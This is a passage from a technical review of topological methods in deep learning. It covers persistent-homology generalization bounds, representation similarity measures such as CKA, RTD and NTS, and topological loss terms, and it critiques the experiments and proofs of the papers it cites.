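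The learning rate could therefore influence both the dimension and the gap without any direct link between them. Tan and colleagues tested this by computing partial correlations, which remove the effect of the learning rate, at each fixed batch size. For the Euclidean dimension, most of the remaining correlations were not significant. The loss-based dimension did better on this test, and they suggest that it may be the more suitable measure. But on the house-price data, seven of its eight significant correlations were negative, so a higher dimension went with a smaller gap, which is the opposite of the relationship the theory is meant to explain.

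They also trained networks from deliberately bad starting points. Each network first learned random labels and then the correct ones, which left it with a larger generalization gap. As expected, both dimensions were higher for these networks with AlexNet on CIFAR-10, but they were lower with FCN-5 on MNIST and with another convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

Changing the width of a network caused a different failure. As a convolutional network became wider, its test accuracy rose, fell and rose again, a pattern known as double descent. The gap changed steadily in one direction over the same range, but neither dimension tracked it, and the Euclidean dimension showed a pattern similar to double descent.

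None of this disproves the theorem, because a bound can hold without predicting anything. Tan and colleagues suggest that real networks may violate its assumptions, or that the bound's term for dependence on the training data may outweigh the dimension.

### Bounds for a finite number of steps

Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, solved the problem of finite paths by using the total bar length itself. Their argument again involves counting separate weight settings. If $N$ of the visited settings are all more than $\delta$ apart, a tree connecting only these has $N-1$ edges longer than $\delta$. Including the other visited settings can shorten the tree by at most half, so $N$ is at most $1+2E_1/\delta$. With a suitable choice of $\delta$, this leads to the bound

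$$2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1+KE_1)}{n}}+\frac{2B}{\sqrt n}+3B\sqrt{\frac{I_\infty+\log(1/\zeta)}{2n}},\qquad K=\frac{4L\sqrt n}{B}$$

which holds with probability at least $1-\zeta$. The mutual-information term $I_\infty$ measures how much the path depends on the training data.

The total bar length has little effect on this bound because it is inside a logarithm. With 50,000 examples and $B=L=1$, the first term is 0.038 for a total length of 10 and 0.047 for a total length of 1,000. Counting 5,000 visited settings instead gives 0.037 and makes the second term unnecessary. The topological version is better only if the total length is below about 0.15.

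Andreeva and colleagues prove a similar bound using positive magnitude. Magnitude is the effective number of distinct points in a set at a given scale. For two points, it is close to 1 if they nearly coincide and close to 2 if they are far apart. Positive magnitude adds up only the positive contributions of the points.

They tested both measures on vision transformers and graph neural networks, which process data arranged as graphs. Each network started from pre-trained weights and trained for 5,000 more steps, again with six learning rates and six batch sizes. They computed each measure's Kendall correlation with the gap among networks that differed only in learning rate and among those that differed only in batch size, then averaged the two. The table shows results for the loss-based distance, with positive magnitude computed at a scale of √n.

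| Network and data | Dimension | Total bar length | Positive magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Swin transformer, CIFAR-100 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GraphSAGE, MNIST | −0.27 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

The dimension performed badly partly because it changed in the wrong direction when the batch size varied. For ViT, its correlation was 0.93 when only the learning rate varied and −0.67 when only the batch size varied.

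Total bar length may do better because, unlike the dimension, it depends on scale. All the paths have about the same number of points, so the total mostly reflects the typical spacing between points. The mean distance between points on a path would therefore be an important baseline.

The averaged correlations don't rule out confounding, either. Among networks that differ only in learning rate, the learning rate can still change both bar length and the generalization gap. A better test would compare networks trained with identical settings but different random starting points, or repeat Tan and colleagues' experiment with bad starting points. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that topological measures also closely follow the generalization gap in image generators, but this doesn't rule out confounding.

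### Replacing the mutual-information term

Nobody knows how to compute $I_\infty$ for ordinary training methods, so the full bounds have no known numerical value. Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, replace it with a stability assumption. Roughly, changing one training example may change the loss at corresponding points of the path by at most $\beta$ on average. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, give the resulting limit on the expected worst gap, which for a fixed $L$ is

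$$\beta^{1/3}\left(2+2B+2B\,\mathbb E\sqrt{2\log(1+KE_1)}\right)$$

They call bounds of this type the only known option when $I_\infty$ cannot be controlled. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) still builds its analysis on a bound that includes $I_\infty$.

The new bound can in principle be computed, but it is loose. With $\beta=1/n$, 50,000 examples, $B=L=1$ and a total bar length of 10, it allows an expected gap of 0.34. If $\beta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, the bound falls roughly as the inverse cube root of the number of examples, so halving it requires about eight times as much data. The bound also depends on the stability assumption holding for the network.

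## Comparing two representations by their topology

Two networks trained from different random starting points end up with different weights, but they may still treat their inputs in much the same way. To check, researchers pass the same inputs through both networks and compare the representations. They can compare two layers of one network in the same way. Most methods compare relations between inputs, such as whether two photographs that are close together in one representation are also close in the other. They don't match the activations number by number, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary and the layers may differ in width.

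### Centered kernel alignment

The usual geometric measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two representations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's mean. The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the dot product of every two inputs' activations. CKA treats the two matrices of dot products as long vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

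$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert}$$

CKA ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation or doubling all its activations does not change it, but stretching the representation in one direction does. Older measures based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) are unchanged by any invertible linear transformation, including such stretches. Kornblith and colleagues show that no measure with this property is meaningful when a representation has more dimensions than there are inputs. An invertible linear map can then turn almost any set of activations into almost any other, so the measure gives almost every pair of representations the same score.

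### Representation Topology Divergence

Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues introduced Representation Topology Divergence (RTD) in 2022 to compare how inputs form groups and loops in two representations. The method starts with two matrices, $w$ and $\tilde w$, of the distances between the same inputs in each representation. It divides each matrix by its 90th percentile to put them on a similar scale, then forms a third matrix from the smaller of the two distances for every pair of inputs. At any distance threshold, this third matrix links two inputs if at least one of the representations does.

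RTD measures how much later features form in $w$ than in the minimum matrix, using an auxiliary graph:

1. Make two copies of every input. Distances within the first copy come from $w$, and distances within the second come from the minimum matrix.
2. Put each input at distance 0 from its own copy. For any other two inputs, one of the two links between the copies has the distance from $w$ and the other never enters.
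3. Add one extra point at distance 0 from everything in the first copy, with no links to the second.
4. Compute the barcode of this graph and add up the lengths of the bars.

The extra point cancels the structure that $w$ already has. Suppose the minimum matrix joins two groups of inputs at threshold 1, but $w$ joins them only at 4. Between these thresholds, the auxiliary graph has a loop that runs from the extra point through one group, across to the other group in the second copy, and back. The loop fills in at 4, so its bar has length 3.

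Tulchinskii and colleagues (2025) proposed a light version that considers only connected pieces. It needs no auxiliary graph, because the total length of these bars is a difference between two minimum spanning trees:

$$\text{RTD-lite}(w,\tilde w)=\mathrm{MST}(w)-\mathrm{MST}(\min(w,\tilde w))$$

An example with three inputs shows how this works. The last row of the table contains the larger of the two distances for each pair.

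| Matrix | AB | BC | AC | Length of spanning tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $\tilde w$ | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Without the scaling step, RTD-lite is 2 − 2 = 0 in one direction and 5 − 2 = 3 in the other. The first is 0 because every link in the minimum matrix is also in $w$. The usual score is the average of the two directions, which is 1.5 here. CKA for the same two arrangements is 0.76.

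Two representations with an RTD-lite of 0 in both directions can still have different shapes. For example, the unit square and the row of four points with the same H0 barcode have an RTD-lite of 0 when their points are matched in order. Only the full version of RTD can detect the square's loop.

Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues used RTD to follow representations during training, to measure the effect of shifts in the input data, and to study ensembles (groups of networks that answer jointly). An ensemble gains most when its members make different mistakes, so a useful divergence should be larger for networks whose predictions disagree more often. The researchers compared RTD with this disagreement and also checked that RTD could distinguish artificial data sets with different numbers of clusters. Others have since used RTD as a training loss and to compare attention maps.

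### Why the two directions differ

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, examined why RTD can differ so much between its two directions. In the light version, subtracting one direction from the other cancels the minimum matrix's term and leaves MST($w$) − MST($\tilde w$). The asymmetry is therefore the difference in total H0 bar length between the two representations, and each total can be computed without the other representation.

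A variant called Max-RTD compares each representation with the maximum matrix, which links two inputs only if both representations do. Wang and Hu noticed that whenever RTD is larger in one direction, Max-RTD is smaller in that direction. They therefore skip the individual representations and compare the minimum matrix directly with the maximum matrix. The light version of this symmetric divergence (SRTD) is

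$$\text{SRTD-lite}(w,\tilde w)=\mathrm{MST}(\max(w,\tilde w))-\mathrm{MST}(\min(w,\tilde w))$$

In the example, it is 5 − 2 = 3. SRTD-lite always equals RTD-lite plus the light version of Max-RTD in the same direction. In the full version, the sum can exceed SRTD, but the gap was at most 3.3 percent in an experiment with artificial clusters.

Wang and Hu also state that SRTD-lite lies between the direction-averaged versions of RTD-lite and Max-RTD-lite. This cannot be right as written, since both averages are 1.5 in the example and SRTD-lite is not. Their proof shows that half the value of SRTD-lite lies between the two averages.

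All these divergences depend on sample size, even when the formula is symmetric, because they add up bar lengths and more inputs produce more bars. If the average bar has length 0.1, 500 inputs give a total of about 50 and 5,000 give about 500. Dividing by the number of inputs only partly corrects this, because bars also get shorter when inputs are packed more densely. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that the suggested default is to average RTD over ten random subsets of 500 inputs. This makes scores comparable within a study, but not with scores from a study that uses a different subset size.

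### Comparing the order in which inputs merge

Wang and Hu's alternative is normalized topological similarity (NTS), which uses ranks instead of lengths. It takes every pair of inputs that forms an edge in either representation's minimum spanning tree, then computes the Spearman rank correlation between the two representations over those pairs. NTS-E ranks the pairs by distance, while NTS-M ranks them by the threshold at which the two inputs first belong to the same connected component.

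For example, suppose the distances (AB, BC, AC) are (1, 2, 3) in one representation and (1, 3, 2) in the other. The trees use AB and BC in the first and AB and AC in the second, so all three pairs count. In both representations, A and B merge at 1 and C joins them at 2. NTS-M is therefore 1, but NTS-E is only 0.5 because the distances rank differently. Wang and Hu's four-point example of the same effect fails because they claim that points 3 and 4 merge at 10, although both are already connected to point 2 by threshold 8.

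Using ranks makes NTS independent of scale and keeps it between −1 and 1, but unrelated representations do not score 0. The calculation includes only pairs that are close together in at least one representation. If the two trees share no edges, half of these pairs are unusually close only in the first representation and the other half only in the second. When each tree's edges are shorter than the other pairs in its representation, this selection alone produces a correlation of about −0.75. Randomly reassigning the inputs of one representation would show the chance level for a particular comparison.

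NTS also uses only a small fraction of the pairwise distances, at most 1,998 of 499,500 for 1,000 inputs. The most similar method is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience and compares all pairwise distances, often by rank. Wang and Hu found that RSA behaved much like CKA in their experiments, so NTS probably differs from CKA because it concentrates on close neighbours, not because it uses ranks.

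The first comparison used 300 points from a single two-dimensional cluster and versions of the same data split into 2 to 12 clusters around a circle. NTS and SRTD showed increasing dissimilarity as the number of clusters grew. CKA hardly changed, and RTD-lite incorrectly showed decreasing dissimilarity.

### Convolutional layers and families of language models

Wang and Hu then trained ten copies of a small eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and compared all 45 pairs of networks using 5,000 test images. Neighbouring layers should have more similar representations than distant ones. CKA, RSA and NTS all showed this pattern. RTD-lite and SRTD-lite did not, and with them an early layer sometimes came out closer to the last layer than a middle layer did.

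The topological measures also changed abruptly at the final pooling step, which averages each feature over all positions in the image, but CKA did not. Wang and Hu describe this as a functional shift that CKA missed, but they have no independent evidence of how large the change should be. Pooling discards the positions of features, so it may change which images are nearest neighbours while leaving the large-scale arrangement intact. Both results would then be correct, with the topological measures reflecting the change in neighbours and CKA reflecting the unchanged large-scale arrangement.

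Language models offer a clearer test of a similarity measure because their ancestry is known. Wang and Hu ran 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, through 17 models and recorded the activation at the last token. CKA was above 0.8 for most pairs of models outside the Llama family, even when the models were unrelated, while NTS scores were more spread out.

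One DeepSeek model was made by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It was surprisingly unlike the Qwen2.5 family when measured with CKA, but similar when measured with NTS-E, as its ancestry would suggest. Wang and Hu conclude that such training can rearrange a representation while preserving its topology.

Preprocessing could explain much of this difference. Before computing NTS, they rescaled every neuron to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without this step, the scores were much lower, particularly for Llama models. They don't mention rescaling for CKA. A few neurons with very large activations can dominate both distances and dot products, so the right comparison would be CKA with the same rescaling. They also chose the sixth layer because it distinguished the models best, so the main comparison somewhat favours whichever measure they used to choose it.

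SRTD-lite gave a higher divergence for a pair of related models than for an unrelated pair. The bar lengths added up to 80 for the DeepSeek model and its Qwen parent, but only 47 for InternLM2.5 and Mistral. The higher total for the related pair comes from many bars, since the three longest add up to less than 1.8 of the 80. Wang and Hu instead attribute it to a few very long bars, an explanation that does fit another of their examples, in which a single bar dominated the total.

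Individual bars can still be informative, since each corresponds to a specific pair of inputs. One of the longest bars in the comparison of DeepSeek and Qwen came from two unrelated questions with the same answer, "I have no comment." These inputs are much closer together in one model than in the other. A list of the pairs whose distances differ most between the models would also include such pairs, though it would be longer and more repetitive.

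Wang and Hu also compared layers within each model. In all four model families they examined, NTS produced similar patterns for models of the same family, while CKA did so consistently only for InternLM. They judged the similarity by looking at heatmaps, so testing whether the patterns can identify a new model's family would be more convincing.

### Measures that need no matched inputs

RTD and NTS require both networks to process the same inputs. Other measures compare only the overall shape of two point clouds. Khrulkov and Oseledets proposed one of these, the Geometry Score, in 2018 to judge image generators. It repeatedly samples points from each data set and records the fraction of the filtration during which the complex has no loops, one loop, two loops and so on. It then averages these fractions over the samples and compares the averages for the two data sets.

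The intrinsic multi-scale distance (IMD), from Tsitsulin and colleagues, links each point to its nearest neighbours and calculates how heat would spread through the resulting graph. Heat starting at one point cannot leave its connected piece, so the amount remaining after a very long time shows how many pieces there are. The amount remaining at earlier times reflects finer structure. IMD computes these amounts from the eigenvalues of a matrix, without barcodes.

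These measures can also compare representations of different data sets, but they do not record which inputs lie in which part of a representation. If one network groups photographs by animal and another groups them by background colour, both could produce ten equally spaced clusters of the same size, and the measures would show no difference between them.

The same limitation applies to the distances Purvine and colleagues computed between the barcodes of ResNet-18's layers. For each layer, they represented each image by its longest activation vector at any position and computed a barcode from 1,000 images. They compared layers with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects two persistence diagrams onto lines at many angles and averages the differences along them.

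In 100 networks trained from different random starting points, the pattern of distances between layers was nearly the same. The distances between layers within one network had an average correlation of 0.91 with the distances from those layers to the layers of another network. Purvine and colleagues take this as evidence that the barcodes reflect stable structure. But the spread of the activations may also follow a similar pattern across layers in every copy of the architecture, so an important baseline would be how much the mean distance between activations differs from layer to layer.

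Purvine and colleagues also removed principal components from each layer to see when the distance would change detectably. They counted a change as detectable only if it exceeded the usual distance between the same layer in two different networks. Sensitivity varied greatly with depth, and they conclude that their measure fails this test, as CKA had in earlier work by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt. Purvine and colleagues did not run CKA on their own networks.

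### Keeping neighbours and discarding distances

*The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2023) takes an intermediate approach that extends representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA considers only the distances between activity patterns, so it already ignores the roles of individual neurons. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) describes topology as one further step of abstraction, which characterises a representation by its graph of neighbours.

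Two thresholds can gradually reduce the distances between inputs to information about which are neighbours. Distances below the lower threshold become 0, distances above the upper one become 1, and those in between keep their relative positions. Setting the thresholds equal leaves only a list of which inputs are neighbours. Unlike a barcode, this list preserves the identity of every input, and comparing two lists requires no homology.

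### Which measure agrees with outside evidence?

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest independent comparison, testing 24 similarity measures on 14 architectures and seven data sets. Each of its six tests is based on a reason why some representations should be more alike than others. Two tests compare networks that differ only in their random seed, and check whether less similar representations go with larger differences in accuracy or in predicted probabilities. Three others check whether a measure can distinguish networks trained in the same way from those trained differently. The groups differ in the share of random labels in one test, in artificial clues added to the inputs in another, and in the amount of data augmentation (altered copies of the training data) in the third. The last test checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

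The table shows their example results for BERT, a language model, on film-review sentences and for ResNet-18 on photographs. For each input, Jaccard similarity is the number of nearest neighbours that the two representations share, divided by the number that appear in either. Higher values are better throughout, and 1 is perfect.

| Test | BERT: CKA | BERT: RTD | BERT: Jaccard | ResNet-18: CKA | ResNet-18: RTD | ResNet-18: Jaccard |
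|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Prediction difference | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.30 | −0.18 | 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Artificial clues | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Layer order | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.55 |

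RTD's inventors hoped it would signal disagreement within an ensemble, and the prediction difference test comes closest to that use. CKA's correlation was significant in both examples and in a third, GraphSAGE, a network for graph data, while RTD's was significant only for BERT. The networks in this test differ less than those in many ensembles, so RTD could still detect larger disagreements.

RTD ordered the layers of ResNet-18 and GraphSAGE better than CKA did, but it was much worse on BERT. On GraphSAGE, it was also the only one of the 24 measures to separate the augmentation groups perfectly. RTD's performance therefore depends heavily on the architecture and the task, and IMD's was no more consistent.

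No measure performed best in all three domains. Across all the experiments, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs, while Jaccard similarity was the best choice for vision. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that topological measures generally performed worse than measures that align representations, compare all pairs of inputs or compare neighbours. Apart from the layer-order test, the experiments used only the last hidden layer.

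The benchmark doesn't include NTS, whose apparent success with language-model ancestry is the best argument for using topology over CKA. Because NTS relies on close neighbours, the most important comparison is with Jaccard similarity, but Wang and Hu compared it only with CKA, RSA and the RTD family.

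## Loss terms that shape internal representations

If a network's loss includes a term that depends on a barcode, training changes the shape of the representation or decision boundary that the barcode describes. This requires a gradient, which gives the change in the barcode when a point moves slightly. The gradient exists because every birth and death in a Vietoris–Rips barcode, except the H0 births at 0, is the length of one edge.

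### From edge lengths to gradients

Take a rectangle with a short side $a=1$ and a long side $b=2$. The long sides enter at threshold 2 and close a loop, which the diagonals fill at √5 ≈ 2.236. The loop's persistence $p$, meaning the length of its bar, has these slopes:

$$p=\sqrt{a^2+b^2}-b,\qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial a}=\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}\approx 0.447,\qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial b}=\frac{b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}-1\approx -0.106$$

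When the points are the corners of a rectangle, a loss that rewards persistence lengthens the short sides and shortens the long ones, turning the rectangle into a square. Enlarging the whole figure also lengthens the persistence bar, so the points would keep spreading apart without some limit on scale.

If the rectangle is slightly irregular, the loop appears at the length of the longest side and disappears at the length of the shorter diagonal. These two edges share a corner, so the gradient moves only three of the four corners. Even in a cloud of 1,000 points, the gradient of a single loop's bar moves at most four points per step.

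This makes the gradient sensitive to noise. A stray point in the centre of a square leaves the loop with a bar of length zero, so no gradient pushes the point away. *Topologically Regularized Data Embeddings* (2023) reduces the problem by computing the loss on random samples of the points, which works unless the noise is very strong. Adams and Moy argue that short bars often contain the local geometry most useful for classification, so removing them as noise risks discarding it.

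Ties are a smaller problem. When the rectangle becomes a square, the slopes jump because either side could be the longer one. Hofer, Kwitt and colleagues (2019) prove in *Connectivity-Optimized Representation Learning via Persistent Homology* that their H0 loss has a gradient whenever all pairwise distances differ, and they note that ties almost never occur if no single activation vector has positive probability. A ReLU layer can break this condition by sending many inputs to the zero vector.

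Networks train on small random batches, so each barcode describes a batch and not the full data set. Moor, Horn and colleagues (2019) state in *Topological Autoencoders* that the probability of the bottleneck distance between the batch's barcode and the full data set's barcode exceeding ε is at most the probability that some data point lies farther than 2ε from the batch. The 2ε should be ε/2. For random batches of two from the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the bottleneck distance exceeds 0.6 a third of the time, but no point is ever farther than 1 from the batch. With the correction, guaranteeing a bottleneck distance of at most ε requires every data point to lie within ε/2 of the batch, a quarter of the distance originally stated.

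### Removing pieces of a decision boundary

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2018), in *A Topological Regularizer for Classifiers via Persistent Homology*, penalise extra pieces of a decision boundary. They use the same filtration as for loss landscapes, with the classifier's score $f$ as the height. An H0 bar that runs from a minimum $p_c$ below zero to a pass $q_c$ above zero corresponds to a piece of the boundary. Repeating the calculation with $-f$ finds the remaining pieces.

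The robustness of a piece $c$ is the smallest change in score that would remove it, and the penalty adds up the squares:

$$\rho(c)=\min\{|f(p_c)|,|f(q_c)|\},\qquad L_T=\sum_c \rho(c)^2$$

The sum leaves out the most robust piece of the boundary, since a classifier must have some boundary. In one example, a small loop surrounds a basin 0.55 deep, next to a pass 0.21 high. Lowering the pass to zero merges the loop with the rest of the boundary, so the loop's robustness is 0.21. Another loop of similar size has a robustness of 0.83.

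Because the penalty squares ρ, its slope is 2ρ. It therefore pushes about four times as hard on the second loop as on the first, even though a few noisy examples created the first. Only the ordinary classification loss counteracts the penalty on the better-supported second loop.

Chen and colleagues tested the penalty on kernel logistic regression, which classifies a point by its similarity to the training points, rather than on a neural network. For high-dimensional data, they evaluated the score only at the training points and linked each point to its three nearest neighbours. Compared with ordinary penalties on large weights in the same classifier, the penalty gave a lower error on 11 of 14 data sets, the same error on two and a higher error on one.

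Most of the gains were small. The average error on the six synthetic data sets fell from 17.2 to 16.9 percent. (The paper prints the first average as 21.63, which is higher than any of the six values averaged.) The largest improvement, from 19.1 to 12.6 percent, was on a data set of 106 examples, a difference of about seven examples. With 20 percent of the training labels wrong, the penalty gave an error of 19.4 percent, far lower than two methods that smooth the boundary but the same as a standard support vector machine.

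### Spacing points at a chosen distance

Hofer, Kwitt and colleagues applied a loss to an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a short latent vector and reconstructs the input from it. For a batch $S$ of latent vectors with minimum spanning tree $T$, their connectivity loss is

$$L_\eta(S)=\sum_{e\in T}\big|\,|e|-\eta\,\big|$$

where $|e|$ is the length of an edge. The loss makes all H0 bars about equally long, at a chosen length η.

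The aim is to recognise a class from examples of that class alone. After the autoencoder is trained on other images, the method stores the latent vectors of some examples of the class and scores a new image by how many of them lie within η of its own latent vector. A theorem supports using η as the radius. If every batch of $b$ points from a set of $m$ has no tree edge longer than β, then every point has at least $m-b+1$ neighbours within β. If a point had fewer, one could pick a batch containing it and none of its neighbours. For 120 stored examples and batches of 100, the theorem guarantees each point at least 21 neighbours.

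The topological method divides the 160 latent dimensions into 16 groups and applies the loss to each group separately. With 120 examples per class, it reached an AUC of 0.76 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.69 for the strongest competing method, which trains a network to recognise geometric transformations of the images. The competing method reached 0.75 with 1,000 examples and 0.85 with all 5,000, so the advantage is limited to small samples. The topological method can also reuse one autoencoder for every class, while the competing method needs a new network for each.

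Hofer and colleagues found that a weak connectivity loss gave worse results than a strong one, which suggests that the loss matters. But the loss may help mainly by setting a common scale. A simple control would be to rescale each group of latent dimensions so that the average nearest-neighbour distance is 2, the value they chose for η.

### Denser classes for small training sets

In *Topologically Densified Distributions*, the same group (Hofer, Graf and colleagues, 2020) used this loss to improve classifiers trained on few examples. They divided each batch of 128 images into eight sub-batches of 16, each from a single class, and applied the loss to each sub-batch's activations just before the final linear classifier, with β as the target length.

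They prove that this can concentrate a class around its training examples. Suppose a region around those examples contains a fraction $p$ of the class's activations, and extending it by β increases the fraction to $q$. If some points of a random sub-batch fall inside the region, some fall beyond the extension and none fall between, a tree edge must be at least β long. If all the edges are shorter than β with probability $c$, then for sub-batches of $b$ points

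$$(1-q+p)^b-p^b-(1-q)^b\le 1-c$$

With $b=16$ and $p=0.1$, $q$ must be at least 0.23 if $c$ is 0.9, and at least 0.34 if $c$ is 0.99. The extra coverage helps only if the extended region stays on the correct side of the decision boundary.

The table shows test errors in percent, with the number of training images in brackets. Within each class, the variance penalty shrinks the spread of activations and the covariance penalty reduces correlations between neurons.

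| Training method | MNIST (250) | SVHN (250) | CIFAR-10 (500) | CIFAR-10 (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.1 | 30.1 | 39.4 | 29.5 |
| Class variance penalty | 6.2 | 28.4 | 38.5 | 29.0 |
| Class covariance penalty | 7.0 | 28.8 | 39.0 | 29.1 |
| Sub-batches only | 7.1 | 27.5 | 38.3 | 28.9 |
| Sub-batches and topological loss | 5.9 | 23.3 | 36.8 | 28.8 |

This is among the better evidence for a topological loss, because the comparison includes plain clustering penalties and gives them an advantage. The first four rows report the lowest test error found over a grid of settings, whereas the last row uses a β chosen on separate validation data. The gain is large on SVHN but nearly disappears with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

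However, the variance penalty did not use sub-batches, and it only pulls points together. The topological loss also pushes points apart when spanning-tree edges become shorter than β, and Hofer and colleagues found that this worked better than penalising long edges alone. A fairer comparison would use a variance penalty with sub-batches that pulls each class's variance towards a target value. Hofer and colleagues also acknowledge that their condition is a limit on the lengths of spanning-tree edges, so the method needs no homology.

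### Topological autoencoders

Moor, Horn and colleagues wanted the latent vectors to preserve the shape of the input data. For each batch they compute two minimum spanning trees, $T_X$ from the distances $d_X$ between the inputs and $T_Z$ from the distances $d_Z$ between their latent vectors. The topological loss compares the two distances for every edge in either tree:

$$L_t=\frac12\sum_{e\in T_X}\big(d_X(e)-d_Z(e)\big)^2+\frac12\sum_{e\in T_Z}\big(d_X(e)-d_Z(e)\big)^2$$

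The full loss is the reconstruction error plus $\lambda L_t$. Losses that compare only barcodes can reproduce the right bars with the wrong points, and comparing distances for specific pairs of inputs prevents this. *Topological Autoencoders++* (Clémot, Digne and Tierny, 2025) reports that an earlier method that compared only barcodes tended to build loops out of arbitrary points.

The topological autoencoder ignores loops. If the inputs form a ring, the encoder can cut it at its longest gap and lay the points out in a straight line with the same spacing. Both trees then contain the same edges with the same lengths, so $L_t$ is 0. Moor and colleagues tried including H1 but found that it only increased the running time.

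The main test used ten spheres inside a larger one, all in 101 dimensions, and a two-dimensional latent space. In the table, density mismatch measures how differently points concentrate in the data and latent spaces. Continuity is high if neighbours in the data remain neighbours in the latent space, and trustworthiness is high if latent neighbours were already neighbours in the data. Isomap preserves distances along a nearest-neighbour graph, while t-SNE and UMAP, both popular for plotting data, focus on close neighbours.

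| Method | Density mismatch | Continuity | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topological autoencoder | 0.326 | 0.822 | 0.658 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.746 | 0.607 | 0.588 |
| Isomap | 0.420 | 0.790 | 0.676 |
| PCA | 0.651 | 0.747 | 0.626 |
| t-SNE | 0.527 | 0.773 | 0.679 |
| UMAP | 0.613 | 0.752 | 0.635 |

The topological loss clearly improves on the plain autoencoder, and in the plots only the topological autoencoder places the outer sphere around the inner ones. But H0 does not capture whether one sphere encloses another, so the nesting must come from the preserved distances. Isomap, which also preserves distances, came second on density mismatch.

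The advantage was smaller on real images. Moor and colleagues tuned every method to minimize density mismatch, but PCA still scored slightly better than the topological autoencoder on Fashion-MNIST (0.052 against 0.054) and almost the same on CIFAR-10 (0.020 against 0.019). The topological autoencoder did better on MNIST (0.110 against PCA's 0.163). Its reconstruction error was about 18 percent higher than the plain autoencoder's on Fashion-MNIST and nearly the same on the other two datasets.

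The main comparison includes no autoencoder with an ordinary distance-preserving loss. A batch of 28 points has 378 pairs, and the two trees contain at most 54 of them. Preserving 54 random distances, or the distances from each point to its nearest neighbours, would show whether the choice of tree edges matters.

Clémot and colleagues prove that when $L_t$ is 0, the H0 features match exactly, although Moor and colleagues had written that a loss of 0 does not guarantee this. They show that the same approach fails for loops, even if it preserves the edges at which each loop appears and disappears. Their own loss is therefore designed to preserve distances within the triangles that fill a loop as well. Some loops still cannot be preserved in a two-dimensional embedding because, unlike a tree, a network of loops does not always fit into the plane.

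### Autoencoders with an RTD loss

Trofimov and colleagues (2023) turned Representation Topology Divergence (RTD) into a loss. *Torsion in Persistent Homology and Neural Networks* (2025) gives the full loss as

$$L=L_{\mathrm{MSE}}+\chi\sum_{p\ge1}\big(\mathrm{RTD}_p(P,\tilde P)+\mathrm{RTD}_p(\tilde P,P)\big)$$

where $L_{\mathrm{MSE}}$ is the reconstruction error, χ sets the strength of the topological term and $p$ is the dimension of the bars in RTD's auxiliary graph. $P$ and $\tilde P$ are usually the inputs and their latent vectors, although *Torsion in Persistent Homology and Neural Networks* compares inputs with reconstructions. Training begins with the reconstruction error alone and adds RTD after a number of epochs.

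*RTD-Lite* (2025) uses the light version of RTD instead, which makes training much faster and removes the need for the first stage. On synthetic data, the result was slightly worse than with full RTD or the topological autoencoder. Wang and Hu tried their symmetric version on Fashion-MNIST and COIL-20, a set of object photographs, using 16 latent dimensions. They did not expect a dramatic improvement, since all these losses follow similar principles.

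The evaluations partly measure what the losses optimise. RTD is one of the four measures in *RTD-Lite* and one of the five that Wang and Hu use. Another of Wang and Hu's measures is the correlation between original and latent distances. An autoencoder could optimise that correlation directly, but *RTD-Lite* compares only topological autoencoders, a plain autoencoder and UMAP.

Researchers have begun to apply these losses to other models. *Topology-Aware CLIP Few-Shot Learning* (2025) considers RTD as a loss for adapting CLIP, a model that matches images with text, from only a few examples. *Relative Representations* (2024) combines the densification loss of Hofer, Graf and colleagues with a method that describes each activation by its similarity to a set of reference inputs. The aim is to make separately trained networks similar enough that the first layers of one can feed the last layers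 of another.

### Do topological inputs lead to different representations?

Joining two networks in this way, called stitching, can also test how similar their representations are. McGuire, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Do Neural Networks Trained with Topological Features Learn Different Internal Representations?*, compared networks trained on ordinary images with networks trained on persistence images, the pixel grids that summarise a barcode. They computed the barcodes from pixel brightness and did not use a topological loss. The images were the digits 0, 1 and 8, which differ in their number of holes, and three kinds of texture.

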